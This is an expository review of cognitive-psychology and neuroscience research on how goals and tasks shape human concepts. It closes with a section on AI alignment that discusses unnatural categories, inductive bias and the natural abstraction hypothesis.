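People who have to predict missing features need to pay attention to every feature, because any of them may be missing next. The label is their best single clue. If an item is an A, guessing 1 is right three times out of four, whichever feature is missing. A very attentive learner could get the exceptions right too, because a missing feature of an A is 0 only when the other three are all 1.

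Takashi Yamauchi and Arthur Markman used this structure in the 1998 study that started this line of research. They left the exceptions out of the inference training, so the typical feature was always the right answer. Afterwards, both groups had to predict every feature of every item, including the exceptions. Colner and Rehder (2009) report in *A New Theory of Classification and Feature Inference Learning* that the inference learners gave the category's typical feature more often than the classifiers did. Yamauchi and Markman concluded that inference learners form a prototype of each category, while classifiers rely more on their memory of particular items.

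### Telling categories apart and knowing what they are like

In this structure, whatever is typical of A also helps to tell A from B, so it's hard to know whether people have learned what is typical of A or what distinguishes it from B. Chin-Parker and Ross (2002), in *Diagnosticity in Category Learning by Classification and Inference*, separated these two kinds of knowledge by using categories whose prototypes shared some features. The category members were drawings of bugs with five features, such as legs, tail and eyes. The prototype of one category, the Deegers, was 11111. Some students learned to tell Deegers from Lokads, whose prototype was 00011.

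Students studied five bugs of each kind, each one feature away from its prototype. Four of the five Deegers had a 1 in any given position, so all five features were equally typical of Deegers. But four of the five Lokads also had a 1 in the fourth position, and only one had a 1 in the first. A bug with a 1 in the first position was 80% likely to be a Deeger, while a bug with a 1 in the fourth was only 50% likely to be one. Classifiers could ignore the last two features without making a mistake.

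Other students learned Deegers together with Koozles, whose prototype was 11000. For them, the first two features were the ones that didn't help tell the two categories apart. The same Deeger could have all the distinguishing features for one student but not for another, so the results can't be explained by some bugs simply looking better than others.

In the first experiment, 20 classifiers and 20 inference learners chose which of two Deegers was more typical. In some pairs, the two bugs were equally close to the prototype, but one had more of the distinguishing features. Classifiers picked that bug 79% of the time, while inference learners picked it 56%, which was not reliably different from chance.

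Another 48 students rated single bugs from 1 to 7. The examples in the table are Deegers as seen by someone who had also learned about Lokads.

| Example | Typical features (of 5) | Distinguishing features (of 3) | Classifiers' rating | Inference learners' rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11111 | 5 | 3 | 5.92 | 6.06 |
| 11110 | 4 | 3 | 5.98 | 5.24 |
| 11100 | 3 | 3 | 5.88 | 4.63 |
| 01111 | 4 | 2 | 4.39 | 4.98 |
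| 01110 | 3 | 2 | 4.51 | 4.07 |
| 00111 | 3 | 1 | 2.93 | 3.66 |

The first three bugs have every distinguishing feature and differ only in the two features that Deegers share with Lokads. Classifiers rated all three about equally typical of Deegers, even though they had seen the shared features on nearly every bug. For inference learners, each shared feature raised the typicality rating by about 0.7 points.

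Inference learners did pay some attention to the distinguishing features. If only closeness to the prototype counted, they should have given equal ratings to the three bugs with three typical features each, but their ratings fell from 4.63 to 3.66 as the distinguishing features disappeared. Part of this drop may come from the test itself. The students had studied the last bug, 00111, as a Lokad, so it could easily have reminded them of the other category. Chin-Parker and Ross suspected that having just two closely related categories also encouraged comparisons that people would seldom make in ordinary life.

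Suppose someone has to learn to tell birds from bats. Both fly, so a person who only practised this task might not think of flying as an important fact about birds. Someone who had to predict how a bird will get from one tree to the next would immediately learn that flying matters.

Other experiments by the same group found similar gaps in what classifiers knew. In one, some features within a category tended to go together, but people could classify correctly without noticing this. Inference learners later did better with pairs of features that went together than with pairs that didn't, while classifiers did not. Yamauchi and Markman had also found that practice at inference helped people who then switched to classification, but not the other way around.

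### Which features people expect to need

Johansen and Kruschke (2005), in *Category representation for classification and feature inference*, objected that inference learners may not have learned prototypes. Because the training left out the exceptions, people could get every answer right with a few simple rules, such as "if it's an A, the first feature is 1". Someone who knows one such rule for every feature will give the same answers as someone who has learned a prototype.

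The two explanations make different predictions if the training consists only of exceptions. In the structure with four features, an A item whose hidden feature is the exception always shows three 1s, and the right answer is always 0. A person who learned rules from these questions would conclude that A goes with 0 on every feature, even though three quarters of A items' features are 1s, many of them visible. A person who was learning what A items are generally like would still tend to answer 1.

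Johansen and Kruschke ran an experiment of this kind with a different set of categories. People who trained on typical features later predicted typical features, while those who trained on exceptions predicted exceptions. Of the models they tested, only the rule-based one fitted all the inference conditions. Sweller, Hayes and Newell included both typical features and exceptions in inference training, and people then predicted typical features even less often than people who had trained by classifying. So the 1998 result depended heavily on which questions the researchers asked during training.

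Rules can't be the whole explanation either. Even in the 1998 study, inference learners were somewhat more likely to predict an exception when the other features matched an item that had one. They must have remembered something about which features went together, which a rule connecting one label with one feature doesn't include. Such rules also don't use the other features, so people who rely on them should stop looking at anything except the label.

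Rehder, Colner and Hoffman tested this with an eyetracker. Most inference learners kept looking at most of the features, though the label alone was enough to answer every question. That seems to favor prototypes, since people who want to know what a category is like have a reason to look at everything. But in another experiment the researchers asked about only two of the four features, and by the end of training people had almost completely stopped looking at the other two. They still knew a little about them, presumably from the early trials, before they had worked out which features the questions would cover. When the researchers told people in advance which features they would have to predict, people hardly looked at the others and later did no better than chance on them.

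Colner and Rehder concluded that inference learners look at whatever they expect to have to predict later on, and pick up other facts about the category along the way. They turned this idea into a model in which people store only the parts of each item that they attend to. When someone later compares a new item with a stored one, the weight of feature i is

wᵢ = EᵢTᵢ / (E₁T₁ + E₂T₂ + …)

where E is how strongly the person stored the feature during training and T is how much they attend to it during the test. Suppose that a person looks equally at two features in the test but stored them with strengths of 0.8 and 0.2. The weights are then also 0.8 and 0.2. If the person never looked at the second feature during training, its weight is 0, and two items that differ only in that feature will seem identical however hard the person looks at them now.

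The model reproduced most of the main results of six studies. To do this, Colner and Rehder had to assume that predicting a feature leaves a trace about ten times as strong as merely seeing it does. They also adjusted the settings by hand and applied eye movements from their own experiments to studies that hadn't recorded any. The fit therefore shows only that attention could explain the results.

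If they are right, inference learning doesn't produce the special kind of concept that Yamauchi and Markman thought it did. But people who study the same items for different tasks still learn different things about them, because they attend to different things. People in these experiments looked at what they thought they would need, which is how one would expect a goal to affect learning.

### Replies and newer tests

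Jones and Ross (2011), in *Classification versus inference learning contrasted with real-world categories*, argued that procedural details don't fully explain the difference between classification and inference learning. In two experiments, they used real-world categories and controlled for the methodological differences in earlier studies. The inference learners still learned more about what each category was like, and they did better than the classification learners on a new classification test, even though only the latter had practised classifying.

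This makes it unlikely that the original finding resulted from artificial bugs and missing exceptions. It's less clear whether this counts against the role of attention. Inference questions usually cover many features, so anyone who expects them has a reason to look at many features, whether the categories are real or invented.

A more direct test would give inference learners no reason to look at more features than classifiers do. Morgan and Johansen (2020), in *Comparing methods of category learning*, came close to this by asking inference learners about the same feature every time. Their rocket ships had three features, and swapping the label with the missing feature left the logical problem unchanged. Any difference between the groups would have to come from how people treat labels.

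The differences they found were fairly small. In the easiest problem, one clue gives the answer every time. The classifiers had to find the right feature out of three, while for the inference learners the right clue was the label. In both experiments, the first with 120 students and the second with 416, the inference learners did better in the first two rounds of training, so they apparently tried the label first. In a harder problem, the same clue works for only six of the eight ships. About half of the inference learners in the first experiment kept following the label and getting the other two ships wrong, while significantly fewer classifiers got stuck in this way. This difference didn't reappear in the second experiment, which used features that were easier to name.

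When asked how they had done the task, people in both groups mostly described rules. Morgan and Johansen found no sign that the two tasks produce different kinds of representation. But the question for their inference learners was always about the same part, so these learners didn't need to learn what each type of ship was like. The result fits the idea that richer knowledge comes from having to predict many different features, and that filling in a missing feature isn't enough by itself.

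If attention determines what people learn, classifiers should also learn more about a category when the task makes them attend to more of its features. Ell, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Learning and generalization of within-category representations in a rule-based category structure*, tested this with circles that each had a line attached. In an earlier study, people could classify by one feature alone, and only the inference learners learned how the two features were related within a category. In the new experiments, classifiers had to use both features. Circles in category A were either large with steep lines or small with shallow ones, and category B had the opposite combinations. Within each cluster, the circle's size also predicted the line's exact angle.

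After training, everyone saw a circle or a line and drew the missing part. In the first experiment, with 55 people in each group, the correlation between the part people saw and the part they drew averaged .32 for inference learners and .19 for classifiers. The classifiers had never drawn anything during training, so they must have learned something about the categories' internal structure. They may not have learned much, though, because in category A larger circles had steeper lines both within each cluster and across the whole category. People could therefore have applied the category-wide pattern to the small differences within clusters. Ell and colleagues report that the result depended on this match between the two patterns.

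### Learning a category by using it

People usually learn categories for some purpose beyond classifying things. A doctor, for example, diagnoses a disease in order to treat it, and some symptoms matter more for choosing the treatment than for making the diagnosis. In a 2003 review, Markman and Brian Ross argued that research on category learning had focused too narrowly on classification and should also cover the other ways people use categories.

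Ross had been studying this since the 1990s with tasks such as diagnosing imaginary patients and then choosing their treatments. Chin-Parker and Birdwhistell (2017), in *Category learning with a goal*, describe a 1997 study in which people classified items and then used certain features to make a further prediction about each one. Those features later influenced how people classified items, even though they hadn't initially helped tell the categories apart, so using a category had changed people's idea of what belonged in it.

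A purpose can also lead people to use knowledge they already have. In a 1991 study by Michael Pazzani, people looked at pictures of someone with a balloon and had to discover the rule for sorting them. When the categories had the meaningless names "alpha" and "not alpha", people were quicker to learn that the balloon had to be small and yellow than that the person had to be an adult or be stretching the balloon. When the question was whether the balloon would inflate, the second rule was easier, because people know that adults have stronger lungs and that stretching a balloon helps.

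Benjamin Jee and Jennifer Wiley varied people's goals more directly in 2007. People learned about categories of unfamiliar creatures to find out about either predators or food sources, and the goal changed which features they used to organize the categories. People who handled the same material without a clear goal did not reorganize their knowledge this way.

The psychologist Bradley Love argued in 2005 that goals and the environment jointly determine which categories people acquire. Both play a role in SUSTAIN, a computer model that Love, Medin and Gureckis published in 2004. In the model, a learner starts with very few clusters and adds another only after a surprise, such as finding out that a bat is a mammal and not a bird. What counts as a surprise depends partly on what the learner was trying to predict, so two learners who were predicting different things could meet the same animals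 in the same order and form different clusters. The environment also matters, because learners can form clusters only from the animals they meet.

Chin-Parker and Birdwhistell tested the effect of a goal on people who didn't know there were any categories to learn. They glued parts from old electronics onto boards, which they called "flux capacitor boards". Each board had nine metal posts, and two groups of people had to fit three connectors onto them. One group had wire connectors, which fitted only some posts, depending on whether the post was open or had a cap with a hole in it. The other had solid aluminum connectors, which fitted any post but had to go between or around the parts nearby. A third group had no connectors and learned to classify the boards as "positive flux" or "negative flux".

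The two types of board differed in their posts and in the layout of the surrounding parts. After working through eight boards twice, people looked at pairs of photographs of new boards and said whether the two boards were the same type. In half of the pairs, the boards matched in either posts or layout, but not both.

| Share of pairs judged the same type | Wire connectors | Solid connectors | Classification |
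|---|---|---|---|
| Posts match, layout differs | .90 | .15 | .46 |
| Layout matches, posts differ | .04 | .86 | .36 |

People who had handled the same boards for different purposes disagreed almost completely about which boards were alike. Both groups were responding to real differences, but the boards could be divided in more than one way, and the goal determined which division people found. Of the 18 classifiers included in the analysis, five seem to have followed the posts and four the layout, and the other nine had no clear preference. Either feature would have given them the right answers in training, so they had no reason to all use the same one.

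Each type of board also had its own large, obvious part, a piece of a computer memory module on one and a stack of silver clips on the other. The classifiers gave new boards lower ratings when this part was missing. Its absence made no difference to the ratings from people with solid connectors, and no reliable difference to the ratings from those with wire ones, although the part was the easiest way to tell the two types apart.

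The attention account predicts these results, since each group had to attend to different things. Chin-Parker and Birdwhistell therefore ran a second experiment to test whether attention alone could explain them. All 30 people now had wire connectors and had to fit one onto the three middle posts of every board. For half of them, the right connector depended on which of these posts had caps. The others had a middle connector that fitted every board, so they had to look at the posts and touch them, but the type of post made no difference.

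Later, everyone rated boards on which some of the posts had changed. People with the universal connector objected less to changes in the middle posts than in the outer ones. For the other group, changes in the middle mattered slightly more, if anything. The researchers took this as evidence that a goal organizes what people learn as well as directing their attention. But they acknowledged that people with the universal connector might never have stored which kind of post was in the middle. In that case attention could explain this result too, if attention means noticing whether a post has a cap and not just looking at the post.

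## 2006 to 2026: are concepts stored or made afresh?

People with the universal connector may never have stored what kind of post was in the middle, or they may have stored it but given it little weight when they rated the boards. Most of the evidence so far is ambiguous in the same way. When people's answers about birds change, either their knowledge of birds has changed or the situation has brought a different part of it to mind.

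The store is the knowledge that stays in memory between occasions, and the read-out is what a person draws from it on one occasion. If goals affect only the read-out, people with different goals could still have nearly the same concept of a bird, and each could take the other's point of view with a little effort. The Wisconsin fishing experts did something like this when they had more time to answer. If goals shape the store, differences between people should be harder to remove.

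Some researchers deny that concepts are stored at all. Others think every concept has a core that comes to mind whatever the context. Still others think people have one stable store and use it differently for different tasks.

### Building every concept anew

Concepts may only seem stable. Casasanto and Lupyan (2011), in *Ad hoc cognition*, proposed that people construct every concept, category and word meaning at the moment of use, from whatever cues the situation provides. A concept would then vary between people and from one use to the next in the same person. They defended the idea at length in a 2015 chapter. Louise Connell and Dermot Lynott argued in 2014 that you can't represent the same concept twice, and Lisa Feldman Barrett and Earl Miller took a similar position in 2025.

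Truman and Kutas (2024) explain one argument for this view in *Flexible Conceptual Representations*, a review of the dispute. People call a small carved tiger a tiger, even though it is neither large nor furry like a living one. If a thing needs no particular feature for people to call it a tiger, there may be no feature that has to come to mind when they hear the word.

Experimental evidence also comes from the N400, an electrical response of the brain that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word and is larger when the word's meaning doesn't fit what came before. Normally, "the peanut was in love" produces a larger N400 than "the peanut was salted". In a 2006 experiment by Nieuwland and Van Berkum, "salted" produced the larger response after a story about a dancing peanut that was happily in love. Saltiness is one of the first things people associate with peanuts, so if a short story can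 override it, context can probably override most other features of a concept too.

Connell and Lynott add that using a concept changes it. In a 2004 experiment by Pecher and colleagues, people were quicker to confirm that apples are shiny if they had earlier confirmed that apples are green rather than tart. Thinking about how an apple looks apparently made its other visual features easier to bring to mind, even after a dozen or more unrelated questions.

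People also describe the same concept differently on different days. When Barsalou had people define words such as "bird" twice, two weeks apart, only about 66% of the content overlapped. Dieciuc and Folstein (2018) report in *Typicality* that Yeh and Barsalou found a similar result in 2006. One person's two lists of features overlapped by 67%, and the lists of two different people overlapped by 40%.

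These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Suppose someone permanently knows 15 facts about birds, all equally easy to think of, and lists 10 of them at random each time they are asked. Each fact on the first list has a 10 in 15 chance of appearing on the second, so the two lists will overlap by 67% on average even though the person's stored knowledge hasn't changed.

Casasanto and Lupyan accept that a stable pattern appears when researchers average across many uses of a concept. They regard this apparent core as a product of the averaging. But they say that the details of a concept depend on a person's past experience, which has to persist in some form. Their claim is therefore most plausible if it means that people store traces from which they can build a concept of tigers, rather than a finished concept.

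Barsalou has recently objected to calling all concepts ad hoc. He wants to reserve the term for categories that cut across clusters. In the 1980s he also described variability in how people represent any category, and he considers the two phenomena separate but both important.

He is right that a concept can be stable even if its members have little in common, and can vary even if they have a lot in common. Someone who has rehearsed a fire drill for years may think of the same things to save every time, though a dog and a passport share hardly any features. The same person's idea of birds may shift with every walk in the park, though birds still share many features. So evidence that concepts vary from moment to moment is not evidence that categories are unrelated to the structure of the world.

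### A core that always comes to mind

The philosopher Edouard Machery defends the opposite view, that a concept is a body of knowledge in long-term memory that people retrieve by default in any context. The strongest evidence against his opponents is Barsalou's 1982 finding that context speeds up judgments about some features but not others. A sentence about a roof creaking under a repairman made people quicker to confirm that a roof can be walked on, but one about a stinking skunk didn't make them quicker to confirm that skunks smell. If retrieval always depended on context, the skunk sentence should have helped too.

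People also largely agree when they list the features of common things, which is hard to explain if each person makes concepts afresh. Nearly everyone calls a carved tiger a tiger even though it lacks fur, so they must share something that leads them to the same word.

It is hard to say in advance which features belong to the core. In one experiment, reading "coin" helped people recognize the word "button" only if they had first judged the shapes of things. Other experiments found effects of shared shape without this preparation. Shape would therefore be outside the core by some results and inside it by others. If researchers assign features to the core only after seeing the data, no result can contradict the theory, so it explains little. Truman and Kutas conclude that neither a fixed core nor its complete absence can account for all the findings.

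### One store, read in different ways

Matthew Lambon Ralph and his colleagues propose a framework called controlled semantic cognition, in which the brain has two systems. One stores knowledge about things, and the other selects the part of it that the task requires.

Dieciuc and Folstein apply the same division to typicality, using a kitchen as an analogy. Large and small plates are stored together in the cabinet, as are cups and mugs, but a particular meal may need a small plate and a bowl. Similarly, a robin has high structural typicality because it resembles many other birds in memory, while a chicken has high functional typicality when the subject is a farmyard. The two rankings can differ without contradicting each other because structural typicality reflects how concepts are organized in memory, while functional typicality reflects what is relevant in the current situation.

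Patients with brain damage provide the best evidence for the division. In semantic dementia, the front part of the temporal lobes wastes away. Patients may deny that a penguin is a bird but accept a butterfly as one, or draw a camel without a hump or a duck with four legs. The problem appears across naming, sorting and drawing. In semantic aphasia, which usually follows a stroke, the damage is mainly outside this area, and patients do well on some tasks and badly on others.

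Rogers, Patterson and colleagues (2015), in *Disorders of representation and control in semantic cognition*, gave both groups the same tests. The patients with dementia did better with familiar things, typical things and tasks that didn't require a very specific answer. When the same knowledge fails in every task, the simplest explanation is that all the tasks depend on something the disease has damaged. Such consistent failure is better evidence for a lasting store than healthy people's ratings can provide.

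However, the store need not hold each concept as a single unit. One patient had lost knowledge of what animals look like, such as whether a camel has a hump, but could still say whether camels live in Italy.

Dieciuc and Folstein also suggested that the organization of stored knowledge should matter less when the context is very specific, because the context then determines which knowledge is used. As they acknowledge, an experiment by Federmeier and Kutas in 1999 found the reverse. People read about rows of palms, pines or tulips being planted to make a hotel look like a tropical resort. Pines fit the plan no better than tulips, but they produced a smaller N400, apparently because pines and palms are both trees. The N400 to words like "pines" was even smaller when the sentence pointed strongly to one ending. So a strong context can bring to mind both the expected thing and its neighbors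 in memory, which we would not predict if stored knowledge were cleanly separate from the concepts made from it.

### Telling people what the classification is for

If people adapt their concepts to their goals, telling them the purpose of a classification should change what they include, and it might also make them agree more with each other. Perhaps people disagree about whether a rug is furniture only because nobody has said why it matters, and each of them imagines a different reason.

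Hampton, Dubois and Yeh (2006), in *Effects of Classification Context on Categorization in Natural Categories*, tested both ideas with eight categories of 24 items each, many of them borderline. Three groups of 20 Chicago students decided which items belonged in each category. One group had no stated purpose, and another had practical purposes, such as indexing a store's stock or a library so people could find things. The third had technical purposes, such as advising a government agency that was about to regulate vegetables. Another 40 students, given no context, rated how typical the items were. The researchers expected the technical purposes to make students stricter and less reliant on typicality.

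| | No purpose | Practical | Technical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that differed from the majority's | 18.6% | 17.1% | 18.0% |
| Same answer three to four weeks later | 90% | 91% | 89% |
| Correlation between acceptance and typicality | .94 | .94 | .95 |
| Items accepted | 47% | 49% | 49% |

The purposes made almost no difference. The correlations in the table are high partly because the lists included obvious members and nonmembers, but even among borderline items the average correlation was .85.

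Inattention doesn't seem to be the reason. In a second experiment, 40 new students explained each situation aloud and spent a minute planning how to classify. Those with technical purposes now disagreed more than those with practical ones (21% versus 17%), and in seven of the eight categories the technical group's answers followed typicality more closely. In a third experiment, students could say that something belonged only to a degree, and those with technical purposes were no more inclined to treat membership as all or nothing.

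There were two exceptions. Students who sorted tools and furniture for a department store seem to have pictured the store. They were less likely to count refrigerators, dishwashers and telephones as furniture than the typicality ratings predicted, presumably because stores sell them in other departments. For tools, the correlation between acceptance and typicality fell from .97 without a purpose to .86, and students accepted fewer items and agreed with each other more. Judgments about sports also varied with the purpose. For a library index, acceptance followed typicality closely (.96). When students made decisions about sports funding or had no purpose, they gave skill more weight and physical effort less than typicality predicted, which favored darts and billiards over jogging and aerobics.

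This is strong evidence that disagreement about borderline cases doesn't come mainly from a missing purpose, but weaker evidence about goals in general. The students had to file and regulate things but not use them, and the practical instructions told them to put items where other people would expect to find them, which is close to asking for the ordinary concept. Hampton and colleagues also avoided purposes that favored particular members, such as that of a foundation promoting public fitness, which they thought would probably accept disco dancing as a sport and reject chess.

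Even if it did, a yes-or-no answer couldn't show whether the foundation's staff had a different concept of sport or had merely decided what deserved a grant. A 2011 study by Kim and Murphy, which Dieciuc and Folstein describe, helps a little because it asked both what was ideal and what was typical. The ideal cigarette is addictive from a tobacco company's point of view and nonaddictive from a smoker's. Taking different points of view changed which cigarettes people called ideal but not which they called typical. People can evidently work out what would serve a goal without changing their idea of what the category is usually like.

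### How many concepts of a finch are there?

A default that one person uses from task to task may still differ from everyone else's. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) estimated how many versions of an ordinary concept exist among Americans. They assigned each of 1,799 people one animal or politician and asked 36 questions about its similarity to others, such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Everyone answered the 36 questions twice.

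A statistical model then sorted people into groups who seemed to share a concept. It favored few groups to start with. If k is the number of groups and x₁ to xₖ are their sizes, the starting weight of an arrangement is

(x₁ − 1)! × (x₂ − 1)! × … × (xₖ − 1)!

For four people, a single group has a weight of 3! = 6, and each division into two pairs has a weight of 1! × 1! = 1. The model therefore adds a group only if people's answers differ from one another by more than each person's inconsistency would explain.

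With up to 100 people per concept, the model found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. The researchers then applied a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have missed, and concluded that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty versions in the population. The chance that two random people shared a version was 14% to 70% for animals and 13% to 33% for politicians. Yet people expected about two-thirds of others to agree with them, almost regardless of how many did. A second experiment, in which 1,000 people said whether features such as "smart" applied to the animals and politicians, gave similar numbers of groups.

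People gave the same answer to a repeated question 88% of the time. Marti and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that every use of a concept is unique. But the questions were repeated within one session, and a concept built afresh from the same cues a few minutes later might well be the same.

They also report that agreement between people averaged 50%, ranging from 33% to 62%. This can't be a simple rate of matching answers, so it isn't directly comparable with the 88%. If a share p of people choose one of two options, two random people match with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never below one half.

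The number of versions also depends on the assumption that people fall into distinct types. If people vary smoothly in how much weight they give to habitat, for example, a model that looks for groups will still divide them into several. Someone who compares finches with other animals by size may know the same things about finches as someone who compares them by ancestry. The study is good evidence that differences between people last at least a few minutes, but those differences could be in what people know or in how they interpret the question.

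### The same objects under different tasks

Brain scans might offer a way around this problem because researchers can show people identical pictures, change only the task and look for changes in the brain's response. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen at thousands of points in the brain, and these measurements form a pattern for each picture.

Harel, Kravitz and Baker (2014), in *Task context impacts visual object processing differentially across the cortex*, scanned 25 people as they looked at eight kinds of object, including cows, trees and roller skates. The tasks changed from trial to trial. Three of them concerned the picture, such as whether the outline was red or blue, and three concerned the object itself, such as whether it was natural or would fit in an oven. For each region of the brain, the researchers calculated

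object information = average correlation between patterns for the same object − average correlation between patterns for different objects

They did this once within each task and once across tasks, for instance comparing cows in the color task with cows in the oven task. If a region responds to cows the same way whatever the task, the two results should be equal.

| Region | Object information within a task | Object information across tasks | Lower across tasks? |
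|---|---|---|---|
| Early visual cortex | yes | yes | no |
| Lateral occipital cortex | yes | yes | no |
| Posterior fusiform cortex | yes | yes | yes |
| Lateral prefrontal cortex | yes | not detectable | yes |
| Parietal cortex | yes | yes | no |

The task therefore affected how the brain represented objects in the posterior fusiform cortex, a late stage of visual processing, and in the prefrontal cortex, which is heavily involved in control. Harel and colleagues could still identify the object across tasks in every visual region, and they describe the representations as perturbed but not completely changed. The prefrontal difference would only just pass a two-sided test at the usual 5% level.

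Later work supports the prefrontal result better than the visual one. Bugatus, Weiner and Grill-Spector (2017), in *Task alters category representations in prefrontal but not high-level visual cortex*, found that prefrontal patterns for a category depended on the task, while those in high-level visual cortex stayed stable. The 2020 review *Recent advances in understanding object recognition in the human brain* concludes that, in most studies of higher visual cortex, responses changed fairly little with the task compared with how much they differed between types of object.

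The timing of the task's effect also matters. Hebart, Bankson and colleagues (2018), in *The representational dynamics of task and object processing in humans*, used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the brain's magnetic fields millisecond by millisecond but locates their sources less precisely. Seventeen people did four of the same tasks with the same eight kinds of object. They found out which task to do two seconds before each picture appeared, so they had time to prepare.

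Information about the object peaked 104 milliseconds after the picture appeared. Information about the task began to rise at about 242 milliseconds and peaked at 638. Objects were easier to tell apart in the conceptual tasks than in the perceptual ones, but only from about 542 to 833 milliseconds. The researchers also trained a program to recognize objects from brain activity in one type of task and tested it on the other. It did as well as it did on the type it was trained on, so the task seemed to change the strength of the object patterns but not the patterns themselves.

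That is roughly what should happen if the brain first produces the same description of an object every time and then strengthens it if the task requires. But much of what the brain registers in the first tenth of a second is the picture's appearance, which everyone in this debate agrees is the same in both tasks. Hebart and colleagues point out that MEG mixes signals from many regions, which could hide local changes like those in the earlier fMRI study. When they combined the two sets of data, the task had relatively more influence in later visual regions than in earlier ones.

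### Stretching the differences that matter

Nastase, Connolly and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Selectively Reshapes the Geometry of Distributed Semantic Representation*, used tasks closer to ordinary categories. Twelve people watched clips of five kinds of animal, such as birds and hoofed mammals, doing four things, such as eating and swimming. In some runs they looked for consecutive clips that showed the same kind of animal, and in others for consecutive clips that showed the same behavior.

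The researchers modeled the difference between the brain's responses to two clips as a weighted sum:

difference = (weight of kind, if the kinds differ) + (weight of behavior, if the behaviors differ)

If the kind of animal has a weight of 3 and its behavior a weight of 1, a running horse is 1 away from a swimming horse and 3 away from a running ostrich. Swapping the weights swaps these distances, so the running horse is now closer to the running ostrich, even though the viewer's knowledge of horses and ostriches hasn't changed.

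When people attended to an animal's behavior, patterns of brain activity for different behaviors became easier to tell apart in parts of the parietal and temporal lobes and around the central sulcus. When they attended to what kind of animal it was, patterns for different kinds became easier to tell apart in the ventral temporal cortex. The same people did both tasks in runs of about six and a half minutes, so the task is very unlikely to have changed their lasting knowledge of animals each time.

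These results fit well with a stable store whose weights adjust, but they would also fit a concept that people build on the spot from the relevant features. Brain scans record activity while a concept is being used. Truman and Kutas say that such studies have no direct access to the concept itself, meaning the knowledge a person has accumulated. In one experiment they mention, people paired ketchup either with mustard or, by color, with a fire extinguisher. The harder color pairings increased activity in control regions, as Lambon Ralph's framework predicts, but also in visual regions that supposedly belong to the store. Truman and Kutas see the visual activity as a problem for the framework, but people might equally have been making more use of unchanged knowledge about color.

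Feature weights can also differ between people who have learned the same categories. *Occipitotemporal Representations Reflect Individual Differences in Conceptual Knowledge* describes an analysis of two earlier experiments in which models were used to estimate, from each person's choices, how much attention that person gave to each feature. Activity in visual and temporal brain regions varied with these weights, including between individuals. The weights reflect what people had learned, so they may be stored, but people could also be choosing them anew at each test.

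*Dynamic categorization rules alter representations in human visual cortex* (2024) used unfamiliar shapes, about which people have little stored knowledge. People sorted the shapes by several different boundaries. Patterns of activity in visual cortex became more distinct across whichever boundary was in use, especially for shapes close to it. This looks more like a local change at the boundary than a uniform stretch of one dimension, which would add most to the distance between shapes that are far apart. However, shapes near a boundary are also harder to classify, so people may have looked at them more carefully. The effect again seems to depend on the current task, since it followed the boundary as it changed during the experiment.

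### A matter of degree

In *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Stable and Flexible Semantic Typicality*, Folstein and Dieciuc (2019) compared controlled semantic cognition with Barsalou's account, in which people construct concepts to suit situations. They found brain evidence for many predictions of both accounts. This isn't surprising if scans show only the read-out, because the two accounts disagree mostly about what produces it.

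Truman and Kutas propose dropping the question of whether a core exists and asking how likely each feature is to come to mind, and how strongly. In their proposal, each feature has a starting strength that comes from past experience, and the context updates it by Bayes' rule. In terms of odds, this means

new odds = starting odds × the strength of the evidence from the context

This could explain the findings that each side favors. As a made-up example, suppose a relevant sentence multiplies a feature's odds of coming to mind by 38.

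| Feature | Chance before the sentence | Chance after it |
|---|---|---|
| A roof can be walked on | 5% | 67% |
| A skunk smells | 95% | 99.9% |

The sentence has the same strength in both cases, but it raises the chance by 62 percentage points for the roof and only about 5 for the skunk. Researchers could easily miss the smaller change and conclude that context doesn't affect whether the skunk's smell comes to mind. A story can also lower the odds. If saltiness has an 80% chance of coming to mind for peanuts, and a love story divides the odds by 20, the chance falls to about 17%.

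This theory still includes a store, because the starting strengths have to persist somewhere, but it has no sharp line between a core and everything else. Researchers need to measure the starting strengths separately, because the theory could fit almost any result if they could choose the strengths after seeing the results. Vivas and colleagues did part of this in a 2021 study. People confirmed features fastest if most other people had listed them for the same concept, and slowest if hardly anyone had. The next step would be to use such lists to predict how much a particular sentence will speed up each answer.

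## 2008 to 2026: arguments and proofs about goals and abstractions

People who think about finches in different ways can usually still understand each other, perhaps because they have similar brains, senses and needs. A machine may share none of these. This worries people who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, because people say what they want using human concepts. Someone who tells a system not to harm anyone relies on it to judge what counts as harm roughly as a person would.

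In August 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, argued in the essay *Unnatural Categories* that people's values determine where they draw the boundaries of some categories. He compared a poison that makes one kidney wither away with one that kills most of the brain but leaves the body breathing. People call only the second one fatal. Both destroy an organ, and people can predict what each poison will do without classifying either as fatal. They make the distinction because they care much more about a brain than about a kidney.

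Yudkowsky called a category unnatural if its boundary depends sensitively on what someone values, and he thought such categories would be hard to teach by example. Suppose engineers show a machine many paperclips, along with near misses such as staples, until it sorts them all correctly. If they then have it make as many paperclips as it can, it might make them the size of molecules. The engineers might not regard these as real paperclips, but they never thought to include anything like them in the examples.

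In a follow-up, *Magical Categories*, he counted the concepts that such a learner has to choose from. There are 2^65,536 possible black-and-white images with 65,536 pixels, and 2^(2^65,536) ways to divide them into members and nonmembers of a concept. Even with four pixels, there are 16 possible images and therefore 2^16, or 65,536, possible concepts. After a teacher has labeled 15 of the 16 images, two concepts still fit, one that includes the last image and one that excludes it. Any learner that generalizes to unlabeled images must therefore favor some concepts from the start, which researchers call inductive bias. Two learners with different biases could classify the tiny paperclips differently even if they agreed on every paperclip in the lesson.

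When MinibearRex later reposted *Unnatural Categories* for discussion, a commenter pointed out that "natural" could mean two things. If it means that every rational being must use the category, whatever its values, then there are probably no natural categories. If it means only that every rational being must be able to recognize the category, then all categories are natural.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

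An abstraction is a summary that keeps some distinctions between states of the world and drops the rest. To predict what a tank of gas will do a minute from now, an engineer can ignore each molecule's position and track only a few quantities, such as pressure, temperature and volume. In 2021 the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, that a wide variety of capable learners will come to use the same abstractions of the same world.

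If he is right, a capable AI system should have concepts such as trees and people without being taught them, and what remains is to find those concepts inside the system and refer to them. Otherwise, a system could answer every familiar question about harm sensibly and still group new cases in ways nobody foresaw. Yudkowsky's poisons are a problem either way, because a machine might share our concepts of kidney, brain and breathing but not our idea of where "fatal" begins.

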